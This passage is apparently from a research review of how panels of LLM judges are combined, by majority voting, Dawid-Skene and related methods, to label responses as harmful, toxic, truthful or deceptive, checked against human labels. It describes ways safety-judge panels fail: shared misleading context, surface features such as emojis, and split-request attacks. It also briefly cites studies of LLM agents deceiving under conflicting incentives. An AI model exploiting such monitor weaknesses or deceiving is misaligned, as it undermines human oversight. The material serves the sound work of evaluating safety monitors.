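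The same effect probably explains the results of a test on hard questions. Ai and colleagues selected the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. The right option can at best tie on these questions, so majority voting is right only when a random tie-break favors that option. Majority voting scored 17.2%, which implies ties on about 34% of the questions. OW scored 24.8%, equivalent to getting nearly three-quarters of the ties right.

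On ARMMAN, OW-L gained as much as 14.2 points, but probably by matching one judge's labels. Its score was 84.30% in all four panels that contained GPT-3.5 and Phi-4, regardless of which Qwen and Llama models they included. The gain is still useful to an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is best.

Ai and colleagues also tested panels with two models from each of two families. ISP and both versions of OW beat majority voting in all 18 comparisons, by up to 7.7 points. These panels contain related models, but neither family has more votes than the other.

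ISP and OW-I did much worse in Berti-Equille's test, which included the six-agent Llama bloc. Ai and colleagues had not released code, so Berti-Equille implemented both rules from the published equations. On MMLU, ISP scored 63.9% and OW-I 58.7%, compared with 62.4% for majority voting. On TruthfulQA, they scored 52.6% and 55.3%, both significantly below majority voting's 65.0%. On ARC and SciQ, both were within a percentage point of majority voting.

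### Judges that grade other models' answers

*SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on tasks closer to safety labelling. The judges decided whether answers were correct or which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. The paper tested panels of eight to ten small models and panels of five models with about 70 billion parameters on three datasets. Dawid-Skene beat majority voting in all six comparisons, but only by 0.03 to 0.78 points.

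The largest gain was on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human preferences, where some of the small judges tended to prefer whichever response came first. When Sun and colleagues corrected this by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the judgements, Dawid-Skene's lead fell from 0.78 points to 0.14. Most of its gain had apparently come from correcting a bias that showing both orders could remove directly.

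The researchers' own method, SkillAggregation, also uses the text of each item and can adjust the judges' estimated error rates to it. With the small judges, it beat majority voting by 4.9 points on HaluEval, a set of correct and invented dialogue responses, but by 1.3 points or less on the other two datasets. Training the same text-reading model to imitate majority votes gained 2.6 points on HaluEval, so information in the text that the votes didn't contain accounted for much of the improvement. The researchers also used 250 labelled examples per task to choose training settings.

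### Can weighting overcome correlated errors?

Kohli argues that established aggregation methods can close at most 11% of the gap between majority voting and simulated independent voting, even when they use the correct answers. This limit excludes the unstable weights based on error correlations, which closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench. It also excludes following the best single judge, which would close 46% on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. These last three figures are slightly optimistic because Kohli identified the best judge on the same items used to calculate them, but they show that correlation alone doesn't prevent large gains.

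Weighting needs judges that differ in accuracy and some way to tell which are better. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had both in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, which combined 33 language-model judges and reward models (models trained to score answers) to pick the best of many generated answers to a question. The judges' individual success rates differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points.

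The Weaver method discards the weakest judges and estimates the others' accuracies by assuming conditional independence. It did 17.1% better than an unweighted average of the judges' scores. It still needs labelled answers for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often answers are correct. The independence assumption was useful even though it was probably false for so many language models.

Choosing which judges to include is also a form of weighting. In a quicker version of their label-based search for better panels, Li and colleagues gained 0.1 to 1.1 points by replacing judges that ranked among the six most accurate with ones that ranked 15th or lower. A rule that weights judges only by individual accuracy would have given the removed judges more weight than their replacements.

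Kohli's conclusion does hold for errors that every judge makes. No weighting of the votes could have produced the right label on the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong.

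## Majority-vote safety panels checked against human labels

Researchers now routinely use small panels of language models to judge which responses are harmful. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested whether publicly shared fine-tuned models are less safe than the originals. Using majority labels from three judges, they found that eight variants of Llama 3.2 1B averaged 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's instruction-tuned version. How far to trust a difference of that size depends on how often the panel is wrong and whether it is wrong equally often about each model.

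### Five judges and 500 human-checked responses

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that accept text, images, video and audio, using 972 harmful requests presented in 24 formats. Five judges (Qwen-Max, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the tested model understood the input, whether its response contains harmful content, and whether it refused. The majority decides each answer, but people review every three-to-two split. On the harm question, 65.8% of verdicts were unanimous and 11.6% split three to two.

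To check the panel, three trained annotators independently labelled 500 responses, sampled in proportion across models and formats. Averaged over the three questions, the panel's majority matched theirs 92.2% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.82. On harm alone, agreement was 89.6% and kappa 0.78. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.84, which suggests that the panel agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

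Such a panel could still produce mostly false alarms on a chatbot that rarely gives harmful responses. The published precision and F1 score imply that about 43% of the checked responses were harmful, and that the panel caught about 89% of those and wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. If only 1% of responses were harmful, fewer than one in ten flags would be correct at the same error rates.

Pan and colleagues analysed 39 disagreements about harm and attributed 24 to borderline severity, 10 to cultural context and only 5 to judge error. Agreement of 89.6% on 500 responses implies 52 disagreements in all. The classification is their own, but it is plausible. They compared human labels only with the panel's majority vote, so one of the five judges might have done just as well alone.

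### Panels that did no better than their best judge

Three studies of medical and mental-health safety compared panels with their individual members. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, adapted clinical case descriptions into 16 messages from users with delusions or hallucinations, and collected responses from four chatbots. With clinicians' help, they wrote seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the response validates the delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people without clinical training applied the criteria to all 64 responses and resolved disagreements by discussion.

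Kappa with the settled labels was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi K2 and 0.74 for the majority vote of the three. An evaluator without human labels wouldn't know that Gemini was the best judge, so the panel was still useful protection against choosing Kimi. But the panel's kappa varied widely between criteria. It was 0.97 on whether the response failed to suggest professional help and 0.34 on whether the response embellished the delusion.

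In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. The judges scored six qualities from 0 to 5 and labeled whether the user was in crisis. A psychologist who had helped design the rubric rated 173 of the messages.

The third study, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), used 50 health conversations with the latter half of the user's final message deleted. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each responded, and the same four models judged whether each response dealt appropriately with the missing information. Two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the 200 responses without knowing which model had written them. Afrasyab, a physician, labelled the same 50.

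The table gives each panel's agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, for the majority vote and for the panel's best member. For Afrasyab's panel, a majority means at least three of the four judges.

| Judgement | Agreement between people | Best single judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, seven criteria | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| User in crisis | one rater | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Missing information, stricter clinician | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
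| Missing information, more lenient clinician | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

These differences are weak evidence against panels in general. On crisis detection, the panel did worse than GPT-5.4 mini only because it raised two more false alarms. The researchers also picked the best judge using the same few responses they scored it on, which favours the single judge. Still, majority voting did not beat the best single judge in any of the three studies.

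A judge that differs systematically from the others is a more serious problem. In Keeman and Keeman's panel, Gemini marked 9.7% of responses to users in crisis as failures, while GPT marked 26.7% and Claude 30.8%. Gemini also scored responses from its own model family about a point higher than the other two judges did. Keeman and Keeman averaged the scores, so Gemini's leniency raised the panel's result. Gemini gave full marks for crisis handling to a response that failed to escalate an immediate risk of self-harm, and the panel's average for that response stayed above 3 out of 5.

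Keeman and Keeman have released a competing judge, and the psychologist rated only about 11 responses for crisis handling. But the gap in failure rates comes from the full set of messages and doesn't depend on the psychologist's ratings.

Majority voting limits a lenient judge's influence better than averaging does, but doesn't remove it. If two judges each catch 80% of harmful responses and a third never flags anything, the panel flags a response only when the first two both do. If their errors are independent, the panel catches 64% of harmful responses, fewer than either of them catches alone.

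### Dropping the items on which judges disagree

Some researchers respond to disagreement by keeping only the items on which the panel mostly agrees. Jeon and colleagues used seven judges to label 563,216 responses for training small, cheap safety classifiers. Three judges ran on Claude models, three on Meta models and one on GPT-4o mini. Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two judges) of 0.232. Jeon and colleagues then dropped the responses with one to four harmful votes, which removed 45.4% of the data and raised kappa to 0.805.

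Selecting responses for agreement can produce a high kappa even if the judges are useless. Seven judges that each flag a random 30% of responses have a kappa of zero, but the same filter would keep 11% of the responses and raise kappa to about 0.62. Jeon and colleagues' judges clearly weren't voting at random, since the filter kept more than half of the data, but the rise in kappa doesn't show that the remaining labels are correct.

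The filter had an even larger effect on reported accuracy. Jeon and colleagues also tested the judges on 42,899 other responses and on a filtered subset of them:

| Judge | F1, all responses | F1, filtered | Sensitivity, all | Sensitivity, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge | 0.319 | 0.999 | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| StrongReject | 0.289 | 0.964 | 90.0% | 93.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.385 | 0.499 | 34.2% | 33.2% |

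Only 19% of the Claude judge's flags matched a harmful reference label across all responses, compared with 100% on the filtered subset, where Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that precision is perfect "by construction". If one judge wrongly flags a response that the others pass, the response has only one harmful vote, so the filter removes it and the mistake isn't counted. Llama Guard 4 gained much less from the filtering because it mainly erred by missing harmful responses, and the filter kept most of the responses it missed.

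The classifiers trained on the panel's labels also scored higher on the filtered subset. Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels, rather than the classifiers' design, were a main limit on performance. But the filter also removes difficult responses, which would raise scores even if every label were correct. Agreement was lowest, at 0.095, for attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, so the filter probably removes many of the responses that most need testing. The reference labels can't be used to separate these explanations because they describe only the prompts, so a safe refusal of a harmful prompt could count as harmful.

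Unanimity is strong evidence only if the judges' errors are close to independent. Seven independent judges, each with 80% sensitivity, would all miss about one in 78,000 harmful responses. In the earlier example, judges flag 95% of explicit harmful responses but only 20% of those written as academic analyses. Each judge also has 80% sensitivity overall, but seven such judges would all miss 4.2% of harmful responses, or about one in 24.

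Jeon and colleagues' filter would hide this weakness. It would remove most of the academic responses, and 98% of those it kept would have no harmful votes and so count as safe. On the filtered data, each judge would appear to catch 95% of harmful responses. The remedy is to have people check a sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the contested ones, especially since Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9% of the items they all agreed on. Manual review of three-to-two splits, as in *Omni-SafetyBench*, can't find errors in unanimous verdicts.

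### Misleading context shown to every judge

Even judges with different weaknesses can make the same mistakes when given the same misleading information. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested six open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six safety datasets with known labels. Each model judged every item alone, then again with added context. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did.

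When the added context suggested no verdict, the average judge flagged 56.5% of benign items as harmful and the panel flagged 43.0%. When the context suggested that benign items were harmful, the average judge flagged 87.5% and the panel flagged all of them. Majority voting reduced false flags with the neutral context but increased them with the misleading one, because most of the judges were then wrong far more than half the time, the reverse of the condition in the Condorcet jury theorem. Dawid-Skene would not prevent this, because it would also agree with the misled majority.

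The judges' raised false-alarm rates were enough to produce this failure. Hu and Qu calculated that judges with those rates would have flagged practically every benign item even if their errors had been independent. When the judges worked alone, correlation did matter. The panel wrongly flagged 21.6% of benign items, compared with the 8.6% expected under independence. Hu and Qu attribute the gap to items that are difficult for every judge, though combining six datasets with different false-alarm rates may account for part of it.

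Misleading context pushed the judges towards "harmful" much more easily than towards "safe", so the share of harmful items that the panel missed rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. Proprietary models varied widely in how they responded. A panel could have the same problem in practice if every judge reads the same summary or the history of an earlier discussion. Human validation of judges working alone is therefore not enough, and evaluators should repeat it with the context the judges will see in use.

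### Disputed definitions of harm

Judges can also disagree because they apply different definitions of "harmful". Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six judges answer the same six questions about GPT-4o mini's responses. One set of 300 responses concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and another set of 56 concerned violence, self-harm and crime. The table gives the judges' agreement in English, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

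| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Did it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

On advice and decisions, the judges agreed about safety no more than chance would predict. For responses about violence and crime, agreement on safety varied by language, from about 0.60 in English, French and Arabic to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the responses with Google Translate, so translation errors may explain some of the difference.

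Much of the disagreement about advice came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges mostly labelled them safe. Haiku was applying a stricter rule, but a majority vote would overrule its labels as if they were errors. Under the policy in *AILuminate*, financial advice without a disclaimer is a violation, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o mini often left disclaimers out. A majority vote would wrongly overrule Haiku on those responses.

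The outcome of such a vote depends on which judges are on the panel. If most of them apply a strict policy, the panel labels advice without a disclaimer as harmful, and replacing a few judges can change that label to safe. Jeon and colleagues' panel had this problem by design, because it combined grading instructions from several benchmarks. The judge that followed StrongReject's instructions had a kappa of only 0.10 to 0.12 with the two Llama Guard models, which use a fixed list of hazards.

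Estimating each judge's reliability from the votes makes the policy choice harder to see. Dawid-Skene would probably give a judge like Haiku low specificity, because it flags responses that most of the panel passes. The low estimate would look like poor judgement, although it would mostly reflect a definition of harm that most of the panel doesn't share.

Human reference labels also reflect policy choices. Afrasyab's stricter clinician accepted 52% of the responses and the more lenient one 70%, while the four judges accepted between 66% and 84%. With either clinician's labels, the best voting rule was to accept a response only if all four judges did. This rule did slightly better than the best single judge against the stricter clinician's labels (kappa 0.56 versus 0.55), but worse against the more lenient clinician's (0.38 versus 0.45). An evaluator who used these results to choose between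 the panel and a single judge would therefore also be choosing a clinician's standard. The stricter clinician still rejected 8 of the 31 responses that all four judges accepted. Because there were only 50 responses, Afrasyab treats the ranking of voting rules as exploratory.

Setting the policy before the models vote should reduce disagreements about definitions. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the consortium combined several open safety models and fine-tuned them as a group to apply the benchmark's written standard "with acceptable accuracy". However, training the models on the same standard may also make their remaining errors more alike.

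The benchmark then grades a chatbot by comparing its number of violations with those of reference models. If the panel errs at the same rate on the chatbot and the reference models, some of the error cancels out. MLCommons has kept the same evaluator and grading logic for its draft jailbreak benchmark, which compares a system's safety with and without an attack. That comparison requires the panel's error rates to stay similar when an attack changes how the responses look.

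## Label-free methods tested on toxicity, harm and truthfulness

When a majority vote disagrees with human labels, Dawid-Skene might produce better labels from the same votes. In three studies on safety-related data, Dawid-Skene scored 3 to 4 percentage points higher than majority voting on toxic comments and less than one point higher on truthfulness, but 15 points lower at picking the safer of two responses. None of the studies had judges label individual chatbot responses as harmful or safe, which is the label most safety evaluations need.

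### Toxic comments and safer responses

Zhao and colleagues compared older methods with CARE, which is designed to separate quality from hidden influences such as length. Their panels had 11 to 20 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters each. For CivilComments, a collection of online comments, each judge rated toxicity from 0 to 9, and a rating above 4.5 counted as a vote for "toxic". The reference label was "toxic" if at least half of the human annotators had called the comment toxic. On the other five datasets, judges chose the better of two texts. The reference label in PKU-SAFER is the chatbot response that people considered safer, and in PKU-BETTER it is the one they preferred overall. The table gives accuracy in percent.

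| | Majority voting | Dawid-Skene | MACE | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 73.2 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8 | 54.8 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| SHP (human preferences) | 62.6 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 60.0 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

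Dawid-Skene beat majority voting on three datasets and lost on three. On PKU-SAFER it scored 54.8%, not much better than a coin toss. MACE scored 73.5% from the same votes, slightly more than either version of CARE, so the votes contained useful information that Dawid-Skene missed. With two labels, MACE is nearly the same model as Dawid-Skene, except that it can't represent a judge as worse than chance.

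Zhao and colleagues don't investigate why, so any explanation is conjecture. A simple coding error seems unlikely, because weak supervision, which also ignores shared influences, fell to 57.0% too. A bloc could be responsible, since the panel drew on as many as eight Qwen models, but it should also have misled MACE, which assumes independence too. Some judges may have usually chosen the response in a particular position when they were unsure. EM might then have separated clear pairs from unclear ones, rather than separating pairs by which response was safer.

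PKU-SAFER is also a weak test of harmfulness labels, because one response in a pair can be safer than the other even when both are harmful or both are harmless. Zhao and colleagues print only one prompt for paired responses, in which they ask the judge which response "better helps the user overall" and list safety as one of five considerations. For seven of the nine methods they tested, the scores on PKU-SAFER and PKU-BETTER were within a point of each other, as one would expect if the judges were answering the same general question both times.

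Zhao and colleagues tested toxicity on 5,000 comments drawn at random, but their description of the data doesn't give the share that were toxic. It was probably below 22%, because most comments in the full collection are not toxic. In that case, calling every comment non-toxic would have beaten every method in the table, and Dawid-Skene's gain could come entirely from fewer false alarms, with no improvement in catching toxic comments.

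CARE did best on five of the six datasets, but only with the right version for each. CARE-SVD was 2.9 points better than CARE-Tensor on CivilComments and 15.2 points worse on SHP. Without reference labels, an evaluator would have to guess which version to use.

### Six judges on a balanced toxicity sample

Balasubramanian and colleagues used comments from the same source as CivilComments but controlled the share that were toxic. They sorted comments into four bands by the proportion of annotators who had called them toxic, then sampled 1,000 from each. Exactly half of the 4,000 comments therefore counted as toxic, so giving every comment the same label would be right 50% of the time.

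The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. Each method learned from the votes on up to 3,000 comments, without their labels. Average accuracy on other comments over 20 random trials was:

- majority voting: 69%
- weighted vote that assumes independence: 72%
- Ising model with the same couplings for toxic and non-toxic comments: 77%
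- Ising model with separate couplings for each: 79%

The weighted vote is essentially Dawid-Skene with two labels, because its weights come from error rates that EM estimates from the votes. Its results are therefore evidence about Dawid-Skene, although the results table doesn't use that name. The four methods ranked in the same order on the other two tasks, scoring 80%, 82%, 88% and 90% on relevance and 60%, 61%, 64% and 68% on summarization.

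The weighted vote can gain much more than 3 points when judges differ greatly. In a simulation by Balasubramanian and colleagues with six independent judges, some worse than chance, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 72.6%. When all six were strong, accuracy rose only from 99.5% to 99.7%.

The toxicity prompt may explain part of the gain on real comments. It counted "inappropriate language" as toxic and included the instruction "do NOT mark something toxic as non toxic". Judges given this prompt probably flag too many comments, and Dawid-Skene can compensate by requiring more flags before labeling a comment toxic. Six judges can also tie, so some of the gain may come from breaking ties, as in Ai and colleagues' four-judge panels. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested neither explanation.

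The Ising models' larger gains suggest that dependence between judges matters on this task, but the hand-tuned settings may have inflated those gains. Half of the comments also came from the two middle bands, where between a quarter and three-quarters of annotators had called a comment toxic. A method can gain accuracy on those comments by matching a narrow human majority, which is not quite the same as detecting toxicity better.

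A balanced sample also makes the Ising model much easier to fit. With six judges and separate couplings, the model has 43 unknowns, 21 of which describe votes on toxic comments. About 1,500 of the 3,000 training comments were toxic, whereas a sample with 1% prevalence would have had about 30.

### Truthfulness labels

Sun and colleagues ran Dawid-Skene on two truthfulness tasks. In HaluEval-Dialogue, judges decided whether a response in a conversation contained invented information. Half of its 20,000 responses did. In TruthfulQA, judges decided whether answers to questions about popular misconceptions were truthful. Of the 5,918 answers, 44% were truthful.

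In SkillAggregation, the researchers' own text-reading method, a small language model (GPT-2) estimates from the text the probability s that an answer is truthful. If "truthful" is the positive label and a judge has sensitivity α and specificity β, the method predicts that the judge will answer "truthful" with probability

sα + (1 − s)(1 − β).

Training adjusts s, α and β until these predictions match the judges' verdicts as closely as possible, without using reference labels. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the answer is truthful:

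s/(1 − s) × ∏ α/(1 − β) × ∏ (1 − α)/β,

where the first product covers judges that answered "truthful" and the second covers the rest. This is the Dawid-Skene formula with s in place of the prevalence, so each item has its own starting probability. A penalty on (α + β − 1)² keeps overconfident judges from gaining too much influence. In SkillAggregation-X, the version shown below, α and β also vary with the text.

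Sun and colleagues compared it with several baselines. One averages the judges' probabilities for "yes" instead of counting votes. Another trains GPT-2 to imitate the majority verdict. Crowdlayer, a method from image classification, trains a text model in a similar way but ignores the votes when it assigns the final label. The table gives accuracy in percent for small judges (7 to 8 billion parameters) and large ones (about 70 billion).

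| | HaluEval, small | HaluEval, large | TruthfulQA, small | TruthfulQA, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 76.16 | 80.81 | 67.47 | 83.63 |
| Average probability | 76.28 | 81.10 | 68.06 | 83.85 |
| Dawid-Skene | 76.78 | 80.86 | 67.84 | 84.08 |
| GPT-2 trained on majority votes | 78.78 | 82.97 | 67.32 | 82.41 |
| Crowdlayer | 79.27 | 83.94 | 67.74 | 83.87 |
| SkillAggregation-X | 81.06 | 84.79 | 68.77 | 84.57 |
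| Best single judge (uses labels) | 76.63 | 80.24 | 69.84 | 83.91 |

Dawid-Skene beat majority voting by between 0.05 and 0.62 points. Averaging the judges' probabilities did better than Dawid-Skene in two of the four comparisons and needs no model of error rates. This advantage over majority voting doesn't hold for every panel. When Berti-Equille's agents answered TruthfulQA questions themselves, Dawid-Skene was about 10 points less accurate than majority voting.

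The TruthfulQA test may understate how well Dawid-Skene handles bad judges, because Sun and colleagues first used a few labelled examples to remove two of the ten small judges. One of the two, StableBeluga, had an accuracy of 43.93%, exactly the share of truthful answers, so it probably called every answer truthful, and Dawid-Skene would have given its votes no weight.

The choice of judges mattered about as much as the choice of method. Majority voting by three of the small judges (Llama-3, Mistral-v0.2 and zephyr) was 68.67% accurate on TruthfulQA, almost the same as SkillAggregation-X with eight. Sun and colleagues tried many subsets, so this one's accuracy may be inflated, and they needed labels to find it.

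SkillAggregation gained much less on TruthfulQA than on HaluEval. Sun and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 can already recognise invented dialogue to some extent. Training GPT-2 to imitate the majority made the TruthfulQA labels slightly worse. With only 1,000 TruthfulQA answers to learn from, SkillAggregation didn't reliably beat majority voting. Its text model learns from the judges' verdicts, so if most judges label the same misconception as true, the model can learn to do the same. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their judges sometimes make correlated errors and leave the problem to future work.

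Dawid-Skene's probabilities could help identify which verdicts to check, even where its labels barely improve on majority voting. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested this on HaluEval with six judges, whose majority verdict was wrong on 19.4% of items. On the half of the test items where Dawid-Skene was most certain, the majority was still wrong 12.2% of the time, which is better than choosing items at random.

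Ba and colleagues reduced the figure to 7.9% with their own label-free score, SCUR. On HaluEval, SCUR combines two measures. The first is how evenly the panel is divided, and the second is how closely the probabilities each judge assigns to its possible verdicts match a prediction from the other judges' answers. The second measure can reveal a judge that is unusually confident or doubtful, but not an error that every judge makes with the same confidence.

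### Honesty and deception labels

No published study seems to compare Dawid-Skene with majority voting on honesty or deception labels. Results on truthfulness can't fill this gap, because an honesty label also depends on what the model believed.

In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), four AI judges labeled the same 600 responses as deceptive or not, which is all the input Dawid-Skene needs. The two strongest of the additional judges had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.80. But the paper notes that these responses have no ground-truth deception labels, so they can't be used to determine whether Dawid-Skene or majority voting is more accurate.

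A separate part of the study does check one judge against human labels. People agreed that 94.4% of the responses it flagged as deceptive were deceptive, and it flagged 88.9% of the responses that people called deceptive. These labels record what looked deceptive to human readers, who had no direct access to the model's beliefs either.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) had several judges grade the same records but compared them one at a time. Every judge found more deception when models had instructions to deceive, but the estimated rates were much less consistent, especially with judges that agreed poorly with people. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes returned malformed output, which the software counted as "no lie". In a panel, each such failure would be a vote for honesty. Dawid-Skene might compensate by lowering that judge's estimated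 sensitivity, but treating the vote as missing would be simpler and more accurate.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tests peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it helps predict other models' answers. The baseline is a language model judge that rates each answer from 1 to 10 and is given examples that include honest, deceptive and mistaken answers. The comparison doesn't involve combining votes from a panel of judges.

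### When harmful responses are rare

The truthfulness tasks and the Ising toxicity sample all had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative items. Sun and colleagues fixed the prevalence at 50% in their version of Dawid-Skene, which suits their data but not most safety evaluations.

Estimating the prevalence correctly creates a different problem, because the most accurate labels may miss more harm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and three judges with independent errors each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If two judges flag a response and one passes it, the odds of harm are

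(0.02/0.98) × (0.8/0.1)² × (0.2/0.9) = 0.29,

which is a probability of 22%. Dawid-Skene with the correct error rates therefore labels the response safe. It labels a response harmful only if all three judges flag it. The expected results are:

| | Harmful responses caught, of 20 | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every response | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Majority voting | 17.9 | 27.4 | 97.0% |
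| Dawid-Skene | 10.2 | 1.0 | 98.9% |

Dawid-Skene has the highest accuracy but misses nearly half of the harmful responses, while majority voting misses about a tenth. Majority voting is less accurate than a rule that never flags anything. Reporting only accuracy would therefore favor Dawid-Skene, although an evaluator looking for dangerous responses would probably prefer majority voting.

The error comes from the cutoff rather than the estimated probabilities. In this example, labelling a response harmful when its estimated probability of harm is at least 20% would give the same labels as majority voting. That cutoff makes sense if missing a harmful response is four times as bad as a false alarm. If the probabilities are right, Dawid-Skene has the advantage that an evaluator can set the cutoff according to how bad each kind of error is.

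With only 20 harmful responses, the estimates of each judge's accuracy may be unreliable. Even if the evaluator knew which responses were harmful, each judge's observed sensitivity would typically be off by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 point for specificity. Dawid-Skene also has to infer which responses are harmful, and in this example the three judges unanimously flag only about 11. If another 10 safe responses contained wording that fooled all three judges, the number of unanimous flags would nearly double, and only about half of the flagged responses would be harmful. The same 10 shared mistakes would hardly matter in a sample with 500 harmful responses.

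These figures follow from the assumed error rates. None of the three studies varied the prevalence of harm while keeping the judges the same, so the effect of prevalence on Dawid-Skene's advantage is untested on real safety labels.

### Refusal, tone or harm

EM searches for the two groups of items that best explain the votes, but these groups need not be harmful and safe responses. If judges react more consistently to refusals than to harm, the model may separate refusals from other responses and still estimate high sensitivity and specificity for every judge.

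Han and Takahashi asked their three judges whether a model refused or complied with open-ended requests, not how harmful the response was. Estimating error rates from such votes could improve the refusal label, but it wouldn't identify responses that comply without giving any dangerous information, or that refuse and then give it anyway.

Even when judges answer a question about harm, the category that EM recovers could plausibly be refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found much stronger agreement on whether a response about violence or crime was a refusal than on whether it was safe. Nobody appears to have checked whether EM recovers refusal by comparing Dawid-Skene labels with separate labels for refusal and harm.

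There is better evidence that judges share reactions to surface features. Zhao and colleagues measured how far a panel's score on a 10-point scale moved when responses had emojis or a fake citation added but kept the same meaning, using a dataset made by other researchers. The majority-vote score moved by an average of 0.92 points for emojis and 0.82 for citations. A plain average of the judges' scores moved by 0.51 and 0.33, and the CARE-SVD score by 0.38 and 0.23. These features therefore affect whole panels, and modelling hidden influences can reduce the effect. The experiment measured changes in quality scores, so it doesn't show whether a safety label would reflect tone instead of harm.

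In a test closer to truthfulness, Zhao and colleagues showed judges wrong answers made of phrases or symbols that tend to fool language models, along with the correct answer for comparison. Majority voting accepted 67.4% of the answers that used the phrase "Thought process:", weak supervision accepted 58.7%, and CARE-Tensor accepted none. On the other five types of wrong answer, CARE-Tensor accepted between 0% and 49.6%. Every answer was wrong, so a method that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The test shows that judges can share this mistake, but not that CARE-Tensor can tell right answers from wrong ones.

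The evidence from actual safety comparisons is weaker. On PKU-SAFER, the hidden influence that CARE-Tensor separated from quality correlated with response length at only about 0.12. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that length causes the influence, and the correlation is too small to explain Dawid-Skene's 15-point loss on the same dataset.

An evaluator can partly check for this problem without human labels by separately asking the same judges whether each response is a refusal. If the inferred harm labels match the refusal labels almost perfectly, the panel may be measuring refusal instead of harm. The match could also be accurate, because a model that always either refuses or gives dangerous help would produce the same pattern. The most informative responses are those that should break this pattern, such as safe answers to alarming questions and refusals that still reveal something dangerous.

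## What a small number of human labels adds

Votes alone can't show whether the judges that agree most often are right, or whether a panel is detecting harm rather than refusal. A few dozen to a few hundred human labels can help with both questions, but the evaluator has to collect them in a way that suits the purpose:

- Choosing a judge or voting rule takes enough harmful and safe responses to reveal differences between the candidates.
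- Correcting a reported rate of harm takes labels on the same kind of responses as the evaluation covers, sampled with known probabilities.
- Testing whether judges' errors are dependent takes many harmful responses, including some that every judge passed.

### Choosing a judge

Berti-Equille compared BP-TD, which gives less weight to agents that share a base model, with the much simpler method of choosing the agent that gets the most labelled questions right and using its answers for the rest. On MMLU, the chosen agent was more accurate than BP-TD from 5 labels onwards, and with 20 labels it scored 80.5% to BP-TD's 71.1%. On ARC, it was more accurate than BP-TD from 20 labels onwards. On TruthfulQA, 5 labels were enough to beat majority voting.

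Tuning BP-TD's agreement threshold on a few labels was a poor use of them. With 2, 5 and 10 labels, the tuned version scored 60.0%, 63.7% and 66.9% on MMLU, compared with 71.3% when Otsu's method set the threshold without labels. Tuning did better only with about 40 labels or more. Berti-Equille also fixed the answers to between 1% and 20% of the questions so that the algorithm could learn from them. This changed accuracy on the other questions by at most 2 points on any benchmark, because each known answer adds only one observation to an agent's reliability count.

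Discounting a bloc helps only when the bloc is weaker than the other agents. Choosing one agent also avoids this limitation. But five labels were enough to choose an agent on MMLU because the agents' accuracies varied widely, from 43% to 83%. Kohli's nine judges ranged only from 64% to 72% on MNLI. With 20 labels, the measured difference in accuracy between two such judges would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the choice would be close to random.

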